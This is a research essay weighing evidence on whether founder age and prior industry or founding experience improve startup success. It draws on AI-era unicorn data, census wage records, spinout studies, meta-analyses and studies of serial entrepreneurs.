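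Antler's figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. In April 2026 the firm put the average age of European unicorn founders at 32 and of AI rocketship founders at 28, according to Tech.eu's *Europe’s AI-native founders are building faster — and younger — than ever* (2026). The average for all European unicorns can't have fallen from 39 to 32 so quickly, since most of the companies would be the same. The samples or definitions must have changed, so small differences between Antler's reports mean little.

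By September 2026, Antler had counted 33 companies it calls "rocketships" and divided them into two groups. *European Founder Report 2026* (Klink, 2026) gives an average founding age of 31 for lean AI software companies, such as Lovable, and 37 for capital-intensive companies in defence, energy and frontier AI research, such as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. In the capital-intensive group, 38.5 percent of founders hold PhDs, compared with 10 percent in the software group, according to Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe's unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026). About 35 percent of founders in the capital-intensive group had worked at a big technology company or research laboratory, while none of the software founders had.

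These groups are small too. Tech.eu's percentages for the software founders are all consistent with a group of 21 people, and replacing two 30-year-olds with two 55-year-olds in a group that size would raise its average age by more than two years. Still, the split is a reason not to treat AI founders as one population. The companies on this list that mainly do research have older and more highly trained founders, even though they also became unicorns unusually fast.

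Very fast growth has become more common. Nolan (2026), in *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*, reports an analysis by the venture firm Accel of 86 companies in Europe and Israel that became unicorns from 2023 onwards. A fifth of them did so within two years of founding, up from 5 percent before generative AI. The share of founders with a doctorate also rose from 9 to 18 percent, which on its own would make founders older, because a doctorate takes several years.

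### Signs that funded founders are getting older, or younger

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz argued in December 2025 that founders who raise money are getting older by about six months a year, and that their median age is now around 40. His reasons are nearly the opposite of Antler's. He says investors have moved their money into AI, where many founders spent years on a PhD or in a large laboratory, and into companies that sell to other businesses, where contacts take years to build. He also says press coverage hides the trend by concentrating on young founders. These reasons are sensible, but the data are weak. A footnote describes the method as "systematic web search & aggregation of publicly available founder information" and gives no sample size or rule for choosing founders. A search that found ages only for the better-documented founders could easily produce an older group.

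A chart attributed to Andreessen Horowitz would be more useful because it compares unicorn founders with founders in general. Swipe File's *Unicorn Founders Now Average Age 40* describes it as showing unicorn founders at about 40 by 2020 and other founders at about 35. That would mean success is associated with greater age even among the most valuable companies. But the description is secondhand, from a marketing website that doesn't explain how the ages were gathered, and 40 is well above the figures from Tamaseb and Antler.

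*05后“上场” 还在求学就开了AI公司* (Chen, 2026), a *China Youth Daily* article about student founders, cites a May 2026 report on 100 Chinese AI companies whose founders average 38. The article says the youngest was born in 1998 and is 28, so these are ages in 2026, not ages at founding. If the companies are five years old on average, their founders started at about 33. That is still above Antler's 29 for AI unicorns worldwide, but by about four years instead of nine.

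On the other side, O'Donoghue writes that the median founder at Graham's firm, Y Combinator, is now 24, down from 30 in 2022, but gives no source. O'Donoghue also writes that the number of accepted applicants aged 18 to 22 rose by 110 percent in a year. TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan on YC's first Spring batch* (2025), a summary of an interview with Y Combinator's head, reports the same 110 percent as a rise in applications. Y Combinator accepts 0.8 percent of applicants, so more young applicants need not mean more young founders in the programme. A shift toward younger founders is still plausible, because Zhou and Cohen report that students and recent graduates made up 30 percent of the winter 2024 batch, up from 10 percent.

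The median age of 24, even if accurate, describes the founders who get into the programme, not those who do well afterwards. If more young people started companies, the average age of successful founders would also fall, even if the odds of success at each age stayed the same. According to O'Donoghue, one reason to expect such a rise in young founders is that hiring of new graduates fell by 16 percent in 2025, which makes a startup more attractive to people who might otherwise have taken a job.

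### Reasons the shift could be real

AI may also have improved young founders' actual chances. David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, quoted by O'Donoghue, argues that nobody has more than five years of experience with ChatGPT and similar models. A 24-year-old who has worked with them intensively for that long may therefore have more relevant experience than someone with a longer career. Berge told CNBC that young people know the newest technology because they have just studied it, and that long corporate experience can make it harder to start over.

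New technology removes an advantage that older people have in settled fields, where they have had longer to learn, but it doesn't by itself put young people ahead. A 40-year-old could have spent the same five years on language models and would still have what they learned in the previous fifteen. For youth to be an advantage, young people would have to learn the new skills faster, have more time for them, or be less attached to methods that no longer work. For some kinds of AI company, the relevant experience also goes back more than five years. Researchers trained large neural networks long before ChatGPT, and someone starting an AI laboratory may need that older knowledge. This could be one reason the founders of Europe's capital-intensive rocketships have an average age of 37.

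Another argument for younger founders is that startups can now do more with cheap tools and small teams. Berge told Fortune that a founder can perhaps do with $100,000 what used to take a few million. According to O'Donoghue, early-stage American technology startups now employ 16 percent fewer people than such startups did five years ago, although they raise more money. Founders of any age can use the same tools, but those without savings, contacts or experience managing a large staff gain the most because the tools replace part of what they lack.

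Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) provide the best evidence that AI has changed who starts companies. They found 20 percent more startup formation in industries where generative AI can do more of the work than in less exposed industries. Founding teams in the more exposed industries increasingly emphasized technical and AI-related skills over raising capital and making deals. If investors and customers now care less about deal-making, younger founders are at less of a disadvantage for lacking experience in it. But these findings concern occupations and skills, not age, and more companies starting does not mean that a higher share succeed.

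Most of the people who argue that AI favours the young also invest in young founders. Antler has invested in Lovable, its main example of fast growth, and Cahn has backed several companies with young founders. They may know things that outsiders don't, but they also benefit when more talented 22-year-olds start companies. Despite the headlines, Berge told Fortune that it was probably too soon for a firm conclusion. Comparing success rates by age among recent AI founders would test the idea directly, but that requires data on founders who failed, whom unicorn lists leave out.

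Some young founders also fit the case for experience better than they first appear to. For *Always on*, Martins (2026) interviewed Yash Patil, who co-founded the AI company Applied Compute at 22 and agreed to sell it for $4.5 billion in stock about a year later. Patil had already spent two years at OpenAI. Another founder had left Google to start a company at 24. None of the three interviewees thought their age was a disadvantage, although they were still learning to lead more experienced employees and negotiate important contracts. In *What It Takes to Build a Unicorn in the AI Era*, Angela Lee of Columbia Business School says the strongest founders understand the industry they sell to as well as they understand AI, because they have worked in it.

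## Prior work in the same industry

Founders who previously worked in their startup's industry have had a chance to learn things that outsiders can learn only slowly and expensively. *Entrepreneurial experience and venture success* (Grežo and Hanák, 2024) collects many examples from earlier research. Insiders may know what customers want and which of them will try a new product first. They may also know the suppliers and competitors, how to control costs, and how long it takes to build a company of that kind.

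Mike Hooven left Johnson & Johnson in 1994 to start a medical device company without knowing which branch of medicine it would serve. According to *A tale of two ventures* (Danneels, Clarysse and De Cock, 2024), he asked doctors about unmet clinical needs and settled on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that often leads to strokes. The company became AtriCure. A 22-year-old would probably have had more trouble getting appointments with doctors and judging their answers.

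A job can also show someone which opportunities their employer is neglecting. The disk drive makers Seagate and MiniScribe developed a 3.5-inch drive and then decided not to sell it, and some of their unhappy employees left to found Conner Peripherals. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) uses this case to illustrate how spinouts begin, which are new firms started by people who left an established firm in the same industry. In the paper's data on disk drive makers, the companies that produced the most spinouts were strong either in technology or in entering new markets early, but not in both, and their staff could see good ideas going unused.

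Founders can also bring contacts and routines from earlier jobs. Former colleagues may join the new company, former customers may buy from it, and investors may trust someone who held a senior job at a respected firm. A founder who has seen a well-run laboratory or factory can copy how it plans work and checks quality instead of inventing a system.

### Industry experience in the census data

Azoulay and colleagues used employers' wage reports to see where founders had worked before. They compared the shares of founders whose companies reached the top 0.1 percent for growth.

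| Founder's earlier work | Share reaching the top 0.1 percent |
|---|---|
| None in the same broad industry | 0.11 percent |
| At least three years in the same broad industry | 0.22 percent |
| At least three years in the same narrower industry | 0.24 percent |
| At least three years in the same narrowest industry | 0.26 percent |

The broadest category is a whole sector, such as manufacturing, while the narrowest would separate makers of electromedical devices from makers of other instruments. All four rates are above 0.1 percent, probably because they count founders instead of firms and the fastest-growing firms tend to have more founders.

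Most of the difference seems to come from having worked in the right sector at all, but a closer match could matter more than the table suggests because the groups in the last three rows overlap. Anyone with three years in the narrowest category also has three years in the broader ones. If half of the founders in the 0.22 percent row had the closest match and succeeded at a rate of 0.26 percent, the other half must have succeeded at a rate of only 0.18 percent.

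The gap between the top and bottom rows is 1.5 successes per 1,000 founders. That is a ratio of about 2.4, compared with 1.8 between founders aged 50 and 30. Industry experience also takes much less time to acquire than those 20 years of age. The 26-year-old in the earlier example, who was thinking of waiting until 32, could have three years' experience in her industry by 29.

A founder's chances may not more than double after three years in the industry. "At least three years" includes people who spent twenty years in it, and the table doesn't show how founders with exactly three years did. More experienced founders are also older on average, so some of the gap may come from savings or general maturity. People who stay in an industry for years may also differ in other ways from those who never enter it.

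### Companies started by former employees

Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, traced the origins of American car makers back to 1895, using a list of every make on sale and a catalogue with a short history of each company. Of the 714 firms that entered by 1925, 142 were spinouts. Another 224 were established businesses from other industries, or new firms started by the heads of such businesses. The remaining 348 were startups with neither background.

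Klepper estimated that spinouts had a 34 percent lower yearly risk of leaving the industry than the 348 other startups, and that spinouts near Detroit had an even lower risk. If the other startups had left the industry at a rate of 20 percent a year, for example, the spinouts would have left at 13.2 percent. After five years, 49 percent of the spinouts would still have been making cars, compared with 33 percent of the other startups.

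In Klepper's study, only spinouts did better in the Detroit area, mainly those whose founders had worked for a leading car maker. Once the analysis accounted for firms' backgrounds, the area's other startups and firms that entered from other industries lasted no longer than similar firms elsewhere. This suggests that local suppliers and skilled workers don't explain why Detroit firms lasted longer. The nine spinouts that came from leading firms and started with the most capital had a yearly risk of exit 87 percent lower than that of comparable firms without those advantages.

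These results suggest that a founder's previous employer matters as well as the number of years of experience. But founders from leading companies could also raise more money. About 27 percent of the Detroit spinouts from leading firms started with at least $300,000, compared with around 4 percent of startups outside the area. Leading firms presumably also hired unusually able people. Klepper's theory assumes that spinouts can inherit competence from the companies their founders left, but the survival figures alone can't distinguish inherited competence from the founders' own ability.

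*Scaling Production*, a later re-examination of Detroit's rise, points out that Klepper's explanation relies mainly on how long firms survived. Like other survival figures, this measure favours cautious companies over ambitious ones. (Klepper treated a firm bought by another car maker as lost from view at that point, not as a failure.)

The disk drive study by Agarwal and colleagues is a harder test of whether experience stays useful, because disk drives changed faster than cars. Five new sizes of drive appeared between 1979 and 1991, and each opened a new market. The study used an annual industry report to follow 153 firms that entered the industry between 1977 and 1997. Forty were spinouts, meaning at least one founder had worked for an existing drive maker in the year before the firm began. The rest were startups with no link to the industry, established companies from other industries,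 and ventures backed by an existing drive maker.

Spinouts were more likely to survive from one year to the next than any other type of firm. They also had better technology, which Agarwal and colleagues measured by how much data a firm's drives stored per square inch, as a fraction of the best drive of the same size on the market. On this scale, where the best drive scores 1, spinouts scored 0.14 higher than startups with no link to the industry. Established companies from other industries scored lower than those startups, despite having more resources.

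Spinouts tended to have better technology over their lifetimes when their founders' former employer had better technology in the year before the spinout began. A third of the spinouts from companies that had entered new markets early also did so, compared with about 7 percent of spinouts from other companies. This fits the idea that founders carry knowledge with them, but a company with good technology may also attract engineers who would have built good drives anywhere.

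The disk drive founders had all held senior positions and had several years' experience in the industry. The spinouts averaged 2.5 former employees among their founders, and almost three quarters of the founders came from research engineering or production. Their success is better evidence that a group of experienced engineers can succeed than that a 25-year-old who has spent a year at a famous company can.

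Spinouts survived more often even when Agarwal and colleagues compared firms with equally good drives, so better technology was only part of their advantage. In *Entrepreneurial performance and innovation in the medical device industry*, Chatterji (2009) used financial and patent data to look more directly at which kind of knowledge helps. Startups founded by former employees of established device companies did better than other new entrants. The useful knowledge concerned marketing and how to deal with regulators, and technology from the old employer did not explain the difference. According to the publisher's summary, *Superior entrepreneurial performance is not driven by technical knowledge* (2009), knowing about marketing and regulation helps founders choose products that buyers will accept and regulators will allow.

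Medical devices need official approval before companies can sell them, so knowledge of regulators is probably more useful there than in most industries. More generally, people may overrate the technical part of what they learn at work, perhaps because it is the easiest part to name. Someone who leaves a laboratory to start an organization may benefit more from knowing how the laboratory chose its projects, or what persuaded outsiders to adopt its methods, than from any particular technique.

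Scientists without an industry background may do better with a business that sells technology rather than finished products. *From Founders' Knowledge to Economic Value Capture in Academic and Employee Start-ups* compares American medical device companies founded by academics with those founded by former industry employees. The academics' companies tended to make their money in markets for technology, for example by licensing an invention to a firm that already knew how to get products approved and sold. Founders who do this need less inside knowledge of the industry.

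### What the average study finds

Researchers who study spinouts probably choose industries where spinouts were important, and experience may have helped most in those industries. Meta-analyses give a better estimate of the usual effect, which is much smaller than the spinout studies suggest.

Cao and Posen (2023), in *When Does the Pre-entry Experience of New Entrants Improve Their Performance*, combined findings from 272 papers. They found that spinouts and established firms entering from other industries had a failure rate 11 percent lower than that of other startups, about a third of the difference among early car makers. The correlation between founders' experience and their companies' economic performance was 0.07. That figure pools experience in founding a company, managing, working in the same industry, and working in a specialist function such as finance, so it can't show how much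 industry experience contributes by itself.

Two other meta-analyses had similar results. Jiao and colleagues combined 85 samples from 2009 to 2020, with 572,888 observations, and found a correlation of 0.095. Grežo and Hanák combined 80 studies and also found a small positive relation. In their analysis, experience of starting a company had the strongest link with success. Industry experience, which they had expected to rank first, came second, followed by general work experience and management experience.

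Grežo and Hanák found that experience was associated with larger and more profitable companies, but not with faster growth. This is compatible with the census study, in which experienced founders more often reached the top 0.1 percent for growth, because Azoulay and colleagues ranked firms by their headcount five years after the first hire. That measure is closer to what other studies call size, since a firm that starts out large can rank high without growing fast.

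In the same meta-analysis, experience was not significantly related to the success of older companies. Founders' prior experience may matter most at the beginning, before the company has built up experience of its own. The weakest companies run by inexperienced founders may also have closed before reaching that age, leaving only the stronger ones in the comparison.

#### What a correlation of 0.07 means

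The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. With a correlation of 0.07, differences in experience account for about half a percent (0.0049) of the variation in performance. The rest goes with other factors, including the idea, the team, the market and luck.

The same correlation looks more useful as a difference in success rates. We can split founders at the median level of experience and their companies at the median level of performance, counting the better half of companies as successes. If the correlation between these two splits is 0.07, about 53.5 percent of the more experienced founders succeed, compared with 46.5 percent of the less experienced ones. With the correlation of 0.095 from Jiao and colleagues, the figures would be about 54.8 and 45.2 percent.

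A seven-point advantage is useful to an investor with a hundred companies, but modest for one person deciding whether to spend three more years in a job. The benefit to that person would be even smaller if part of the advantage reflects the kind of people who get experience rather than what they learn from it.

As with founder age, a small average difference like this can go with a doubled chance of a very rare success. If the performance of both groups followed a bell curve, and the curve for experienced founders were shifted up by 0.14 standard deviations, the correlation between experience and performance would be 0.07. (A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average.) About 53 percent of experienced founders would beat the overall median, compared with 47 percent of the others. But experienced founders would reach the top 0.1 percent about 1.6 times as often,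 because the curves fall so steeply there that a small shift changes the proportions much more.

The census study's largest ratio, 2.4, would need a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or a correlation of 0.13. That correlation is higher than any of the averages above, but the census figures compare people with no experience in the sector to people with at least three years in exactly the right line of work. Two such different groups should show a larger gap than everyone above the median compared with everyone below it. Real company sizes also don't follow a bell curve, so the calculation shows only that the two kinds of result are compatible.

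The average effect of experience is small, and it matters more to a founder who would be content with a sound company of ordinary size. A founder who cares only about an exceptional result has more to gain from experience in relative terms, but would still have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the top 0.1 percent.

### When experience gets in the way

An average effect near zero can also result from experience helping a lot in some cases and doing harm in others. Danneels and colleagues cite earlier studies that found positive effects of industry experience, others that found none, and one by Shrader and Siegel (2007) that unexpectedly found a negative effect.

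They suggest that the answer depends on whether a technology company starts from a need or a technology. Loop Earplugs began with a need. One of its founders had tinnitus and loved concerts, but the available earplugs spoiled the sound, hurt to wear and looked bad. The founders then worked with several universities to find a technology that would reduce noise evenly. Yesse Technologies began with smell sensors from its founder's doctoral research on genetically modified mice, and had to look for customers. It decided that fragrance and diagnostics companies needed the sensors most.

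Danneels and colleagues expected deep experience of a single market to help companies that start from a need, like Loop, and to hinder companies that start from a technology, like Yesse. People tend to search in areas they already know. If Yesse's founder had spent ten years in the perfume business, she might have sold the sensors to perfume makers without considering hospitals. The researchers expected deep technical experience to have the opposite effects. An expert in one material, for example, may try to make everything out of it. Broad experience should help a company find whichever it still lacks, a technology or a market, so a company with a technology and no customers would benefit from founders who know several markets.

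They tested these ideas on 203 young technology companies in Flanders and found that the same kinds of experience had contrasting effects on the two types of company. A researcher who builds an organization around a method from their doctorate is in much the same position as Yesse's founder, and might benefit more from a few months with several possible users of the method than from years with one.

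Habits can also cause trouble, and routines that help a founder in the first year may hold the company back by the fifth. Management scholars use the term "competency trap" for when people keep doing what they are good at after a better method has appeared. For example, a team from a company that tests every product for a year may keep doing so in a market where the product is out of date in six months.

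Hashai and Zahra (2021), in *Founder team prior work experience*, studied 153 Israeli high-technology startups. They sorted the founding teams into four groups by whether the founders had worked in the startup's industry and whether they had worked at the same firm. The effects on growth differed significantly between the groups and changed as the startups got older and gained experience of their own, so a single figure for the effect of industry experience would have left out both differences.

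Cao and Posen found a weaker link between experience and performance in industries that depend heavily on knowledge or technology, though this doesn't mean the link there was absent or negative. Fast-changing technology could be one reason, since what people learned five years ago may no longer apply. More of the important knowledge in these industries may also be available in papers and patents. But the pattern doesn't always hold. Disk drive technology changed very quickly, and founders from that industry still did best.

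Nobody has direct experience in an entirely new industry, such as American car making in 1895, so the useful comparison is between different kinds of related work. In Klepper's data, established businesses that moved into cars had a yearly risk of exit 37 percent lower than startups with no such background. Compared with established businesses from less related industries, those that made carriages and wagons, bicycles or engines already knew how to build part of a car, and their risk was a further 30 percent lower. Machine learning engineering or computer security might play a similar role in alignment research, but the car makers brought whole workshops and staffs, so their success is weaker evidence about one person who changes fields.

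## Whether experience improves founders or marks people who would succeed anyway

Founders with experience did better in most of the studies above, usually by a small margin. A 26-year-old who takes a job to gain experience before starting a company improves her odds only if the job changes what she can do. If experienced founders do better only because capable people tend both to get good jobs and to start good companies, she will be no more likely to succeed at 32 than she was at 26.

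### What each explanation predicts

If founders learn from experience, the same person should do better on later attempts, and the gain should be largest when the new venture resembles the earlier work. A founder's knowledge of customers should also help more if she left the industry last year than ten years ago.

If ability explains the link between experience and success, the apparent benefit of experience should shrink among founders who earned similar wages, because employers tend to pay able people more. If savings explain it, most of the benefit should disappear among founders with similar amounts of money, and a grant could replace what founders would otherwise save from years of salary.

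High pay can also make experienced founders look better, because only a strong idea will tempt them to leave their jobs. Suppose a woman has one business idea a year, and each is equally likely to be worth $50,000, $150,000 or $400,000 a year to her. At 26 she earns $100,000 and would leave her job for either of the better two, which are worth $275,000 on average. At 36 she earns $300,000 and would leave only for the best. Any company she starts at 36 will look better than the average one she would have started at 26, even though she has learned nothing. She is also half as likely to start one in any given year. At 26 she could have matched the results she gets at 36 by turning down the $150,000 ideas too.

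Founders who give up high salaries may also run their companies differently. *Cash-out or flame-out! Opportunity cost and entrepreneurial strategy* (Arora and Nandkumar, 2009) models a company that, in each period, pays off through a sale or stock market listing, fails, or carries on. If P is the quality of the company and m is how hard the founder pushes for a quick result, the chance of a payoff is m × P, the chance of failure is m × (1 − P), and the chance of carrying on is 1 − m. Founders who give up a high salary push harder because each extra year costs them more in lost pay.

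Two companies of equal quality can each have a 40 percent chance of eventually paying off (P = 0.4) while their founders set different values of m, the yearly chance that an undecided company either pays off or fails. With m at 0.2, a company has a 27 percent chance of paying off within five years and a 40 percent chance of failing. With m at 0.4, those chances are 37 and 55 percent. A study that counted successes after five years would therefore favour the faster founder.

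Arora and Nandkumar tested the model on 286 information security startups, using founders' work experience to measure what they gave up to start a company. More experienced founders were more likely both to cash out and to fail. If experience had only taught them to run a startup better, they should have failed less often, so impatience probably explains some of why they cashed out more often.

### Employment and wage records

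Danish government records link workers to their employers, so researchers can see where the people in a new company worked before. In *Re-Examining the Industry Experience–Venture Survival Relationship*, Guenther and Shaver (2023) used these records to test the usual explanation for why industry experience helps, which is that people apply knowledge specific to the industry. They first replicated the familiar result that new companies survive longer when they employ people from the same industry. They then tested whether several other relationships in the records, taken together, fitted that explanation.

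Several of the patterns were hard to explain if industry knowledge was the cause of survival, and Guenther and Shaver concluded that it probably wasn't. People with industry experience also tend to have higher wages and more work experience of every kind, and these two characteristics explained survival better.

This weakens the case for industry experience more than the case for work experience in general. General experience could help by teaching people skills such as hiring and budgeting. Wages are harder to interpret because they reflect ability, what people have learned, and how good an idea has to be before they will leave their jobs. The study also concerns survival, and industry knowledge might matter more for growth.

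Azoulay and colleagues found that founders of the fastest-growing American companies had earned very high wages in their previous jobs. This is evidence against the idea that successful founders couldn't fit into ordinary jobs. But we would expect it under all of the explanations above, since high earners tend to be capable, have had more chance to learn and save, and have more to lose by leaving.

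The same researchers tried to hold ability constant by following a few famous founders over time. For each date, they calculated the factor by which the share prices of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google rose over the following years. This factor tended to peak when the founders were between 36 and 48, well after they had started their companies. If Bill Gates or Steve Jobs had been at their best at 21, we might expect the fastest growth to have come earlier.

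Four companies are weak evidence, however, especially when the researchers already knew that all four had become enormous. Each company grew older along with its founder, so the data can't separate a founder's improvement from the effects of a larger staff or a more mature product. Share prices also exist only after a company lists on the stock market. Google listed when its founders were about 31, so its multiple could not have peaked in their twenties, however good they were then.

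### Founders who try again

People who start more than one company offer a better test, because researchers can compare their results before and after they gained experience. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that raised venture capital up to 2000. It counts a company as a success if the company had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007.

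The predicted success rate was 25.0 percent for people in a second or later venture and 20.9 percent for first-time founders, after adjusting for industry, year, location and other differences. The gap nearly disappears for people whose earlier company had failed, so it may not reflect a benefit of experience. The table gives the predicted success rates in percent. The two right-hand columns treat each company as one case, and the last column compares companies backed by the same venture capital firm.

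| Record | By founder | By company | By company, same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First venture | 20.9 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| Earlier venture failed | 21.8 | 21.3 | 18.7 |
| Earlier venture succeeded | 30.3 | 30.7 | 28.9 |

(People often quote 18 percent for first-time founders and 20 percent for those who had failed. These figures come from an earlier draft, and Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, repeats them.)

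Gompers and colleagues concluded that experience by itself does not improve the odds of success, and that skill probably matters more. The results for founders who had failed before are less clear-cut. Companies with such a founder succeeded about four percentage points more often than those with only first-time founders, but the gap shrinks to about one point among companies with the same investor, which suggests that much of the advantage came from who backed them.

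Comparing failed founders with first-time founders may also hide some learning, because first-time founders include people who are about to succeed, while those who have failed should include fewer of the most able. If all first-time founders tried again and none had learned anything, their overall success rate would stay at 20.9 percent. Since previously successful founders succeed 30.3 percent of the time, those who had failed would then succeed 18.4 percent of the time. In fact, founders who had failed before succeeded 21.8 percent of the time. If everyone tried again at the observed rates, the overall rate would rise to 23.6 percent, a relative gain of about 13 percent.

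That gain could reflect learning, but it could also reflect which founders investors chose to back. A founder who raises money again after a failure has probably impressed someone, and the many who couldn't are missing from the data. The 13 percent is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate what founders learned.

Previously successful founders may not owe their advantage entirely to skill. Timing mattered a great deal in these data, where about 52 percent of computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had chosen a good industry and year the first time were more likely to do so again, which suggests that timing is partly a skill. Their next companies also tended to outperform others in the same industry, and Gompers and colleagues think this is because the founders' record attracted better staff, suppliers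 and customers. If so, a founder whose first success was luck could gain the same advantage.

### Following the same person

The average success rate of repeat founders can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to learning. In the data used by Gompers and colleagues, people who went on to start another company succeeded 36.7 percent of the time with their first and 29.1 percent with later ones. People whose first company did well probably found it easier to raise money for another, so the group had unusually good first results, and the later drop doesn't necessarily mean they became worse founders.

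When people keep trying until they succeed, experience can appear to help even if it doesn't. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 50 percent chance of success at every attempt and stop once they succeed. The 500 who fail the first time try again, and 250 of them succeed. Among these 500 people, the success rate rises from zero on their first attempt to 50 percent on their second, even though nobody learned anything. Comparing each person's later attempts with their own earlier ones removes fixed differences in ability, but it does not remove this error.

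Lafontaine and Shaw (2016), in *Serial Entrepreneurship*, found evidence that small retail business owners learn from experience. They studied every retail goods and services establishment that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011, 25.6 percent of which were run by repeat owners. Owners with earlier business experience kept their next business open longer, and the pattern held in comparisons of businesses run by the same person. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) explains that if talent alone were responsible, an owner's success rate would stay the same throughout, but these owners' success rates rose.

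In an earlier version of the study, Lafontaine and Shaw (2014) found that experience in another kind of retail business also helped, though less than experience in the same kind. Restaurants were an exception. This fits the idea that owners learn some general skills. But people whose shop does well have less reason to open another, so some of the improvement could come from people who tried until they succeeded.

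*Serial entrepreneurship, learning by doing and self-selection* (Rocha, Carneiro and Varum, 2013) shows how much difference such selection can make. The Portuguese study followed 219,462 people who had left their first business, 35,202 of whom later owned another. Of these repeat owners, 13 percent had lasted five years in their first business and 41 percent lasted that long in their second. The first figure was bound to be low because the study included only people who had left their first business.

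Rocha and colleagues looked at whether owners with more experience lasted longer in their second business. In a simple analysis, each extra year of running the first business was associated with a 1.5 percent lower risk of leaving the second, and staying in the same industry with a 22 percent lower risk. They then modelled the decision to start a second business together with how long owners lasted in it. Unmeasured qualities that made people more likely to return also helped them stay in business. Once the researchers allowed for this, the benefit of extra years disappeared and the advantage of staying in the same industry fell to 15 percent.

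The correction depends on how well the model describes who returns, but other research has found something similar. According to Rocha and colleagues, Chen's 2013 study of about 3,200 American repeat founders found that ability explained most of their better early results, except when they stayed in a closely related industry. Those results conflict with the Danish survival study on whether industry knowledge is useful, though the Portuguese and American founders had owned a business in the industry, while many people in the Danish study had only worked in it.

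#### Young founders in Denmark

*Coming of Age* (Shaw and Sørensen, 2022) provides the most encouraging evidence for founding young. Shaw and Sørensen followed the sales of new Danish firms from 2001 to 2016, paying particular attention to people starting their first firm between their mid-twenties and early thirties. The young founders who started a second firm nearly doubled their sales from the first to the second.

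Among founders of all ages, the average repeat founder's first firm was 57 percent larger on its opening day than the firm of someone who would only ever start one. Neither person had run a firm in the data before then, so founding experience can't explain the difference.

Repeat founders' second firms were even larger than their first, including when the researchers compared each founder's second firm only with her own first. Productivity, which accounts for staff and capital, also rose, but by less than sales. However, 83 percent of repeat founders kept the first firm open when they started the second, so they could draw on its profits and contacts. The other 17 percent closed one firm before opening another. Their first firms had sales fairly close to those of one-time founders, and their second firms were 79 percent larger.

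Founders who closed one firm before opening another are the more persuasive example of learning, because they had no obvious advantage at the start. But people tend to close firms after poor results, and their next result would usually be closer to normal even if they learned nothing. They also grew older between firms. Shaw and Sørensen compare the rise in sales to the rise in employees' wages with age, and a person who spent the same years in a job might have improved just as much. The study therefore gives a young founder reason to expect to improve, but not faster than she would as an employee.

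### Talent, experience and unfamiliar work

Founding experience might matter more in some settings than others. Eesley and Roberts studied this in *Are You Experienced or Are You Talented?*, using a survey of MIT alumni in which 2,111 founders described all the companies they had started. Nearly half had started more than one. The researchers measured experience by the number of earlier companies and performance by revenue.

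They derived their measure of talent from the same revenues. A founder whose companies consistently earned more than expected received a higher talent score, and the researchers then used that score to predict how much the companies earned. The strong link they found between talent and revenue was therefore partly built into the method, so it doesn't show how much success comes from talent. They reported largely similar results when they used educational degrees instead, which avoids the circularity, but a degree is a form of training as well as a sign of ability.

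The evidence on experience is also less solid than it appears. The raw correlation between the number of earlier companies and revenue was practically zero (−0.03). The positive effect appeared only after Eesley and Roberts adjusted for the talent score and other differences between companies.

With those adjustments, each earlier company was associated with about 73 percent more revenue when the new company's technology was familiar, but only about 26 percent more when it was novel. Talent, by contrast, mattered more in unfamiliar conditions. This would make sense if experienced founders reuse solutions that worked before, while talented founders are better at working out new ones. Toft-Kehler, Wennberg and Kim (2014), in *Practice makes perfect*, likewise found that founding experience helped more when the earlier and current ventures were similar in industry, place and time. They also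 found that people needed several attempts to benefit.

Eesley and Roberts used the internet boom to study how a sudden change in an industry affects the value of founding experience. They compared software companies founded before and after 1997, and wrote that the effect of experience became negative afterwards. In their results table, however, the effect appears to have shrunk but stayed positive. The coefficient for experience falls from 0.94 to 0.58, so each company a founder had previously started was still associated with higher revenue. (The text of the paper gives the change as −3.63, while the table gives −0.363.)

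This gives a researcher who wants to found an organization in a field that changes every year a reason to expect less from previous founding experience. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work experience, which the study did not compare with talent. Research is also inconsistent on whether founding experience affects how long people stay with a venture, according to a review of 22 papers in *A little bit of knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Toft-Kehler, 2016).

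### Predicting success from founders' careers

Investors want to know which founders will succeed, whether or not experience is the cause. VCBench is a set of anonymized founder profiles for testing how well computer models can predict success. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) trained a model on 3,600 of these profiles. Founders in this group who had previously sold a company or taken one public succeeded much more often than the others.

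| Earlier sales or listings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 percent |
| One | 22.8 percent |
| Two | 60.0 percent |

The last figure is very uncertain. Only 106 founders in the training data had an earlier sale or listing, and 24.5 percent of them succeeded. For those totals to fit the rates in the table, the group with two earlier sales or listings must have contained about five people, three of whom succeeded. If their true success rate were 23 percent, the same as for founders with one, three or more out of five would succeed by chance about one time in twelve.

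The difference between founders who had sold no companies and those who had sold one is based on more people and is probably real, but it compares people who have already succeeded with everyone else. Someone who has sold a company may have learned a lot, but she may also have more ability, more money, better contacts and a reputation that attracts investors. The profiles can't separate the effects of these advantages, because she acquired or demonstrated all of them in the same sale.

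Another result in the paper comes closer to testing experience. Ihlamur tried a rule that predicted success for anyone who had founded a company before and held a top executive post. Only 11.1 percent of these people succeeded, compared with 9 percent of all founders. As in the venture capital data, having founded before does little to help an investor predict success unless the earlier company did well. Earlier success is also rare among successful founders. In the sample that Ihlamur set aside to check the model, 68 of the 81 founders who succeeded had no earlier sale or listing.

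### How large the effect could be

None of these studies measures the effect of a few years' work on a founder who would otherwise have started at once. The rough calculation from the venture capital data suggests that an earlier attempt improves the odds of success by at most about 13 percent in relative terms. In Portugal, about a third of the apparent advantage of staying in the same industry came from which founders chose to return, and extra years of ownership had no effect.

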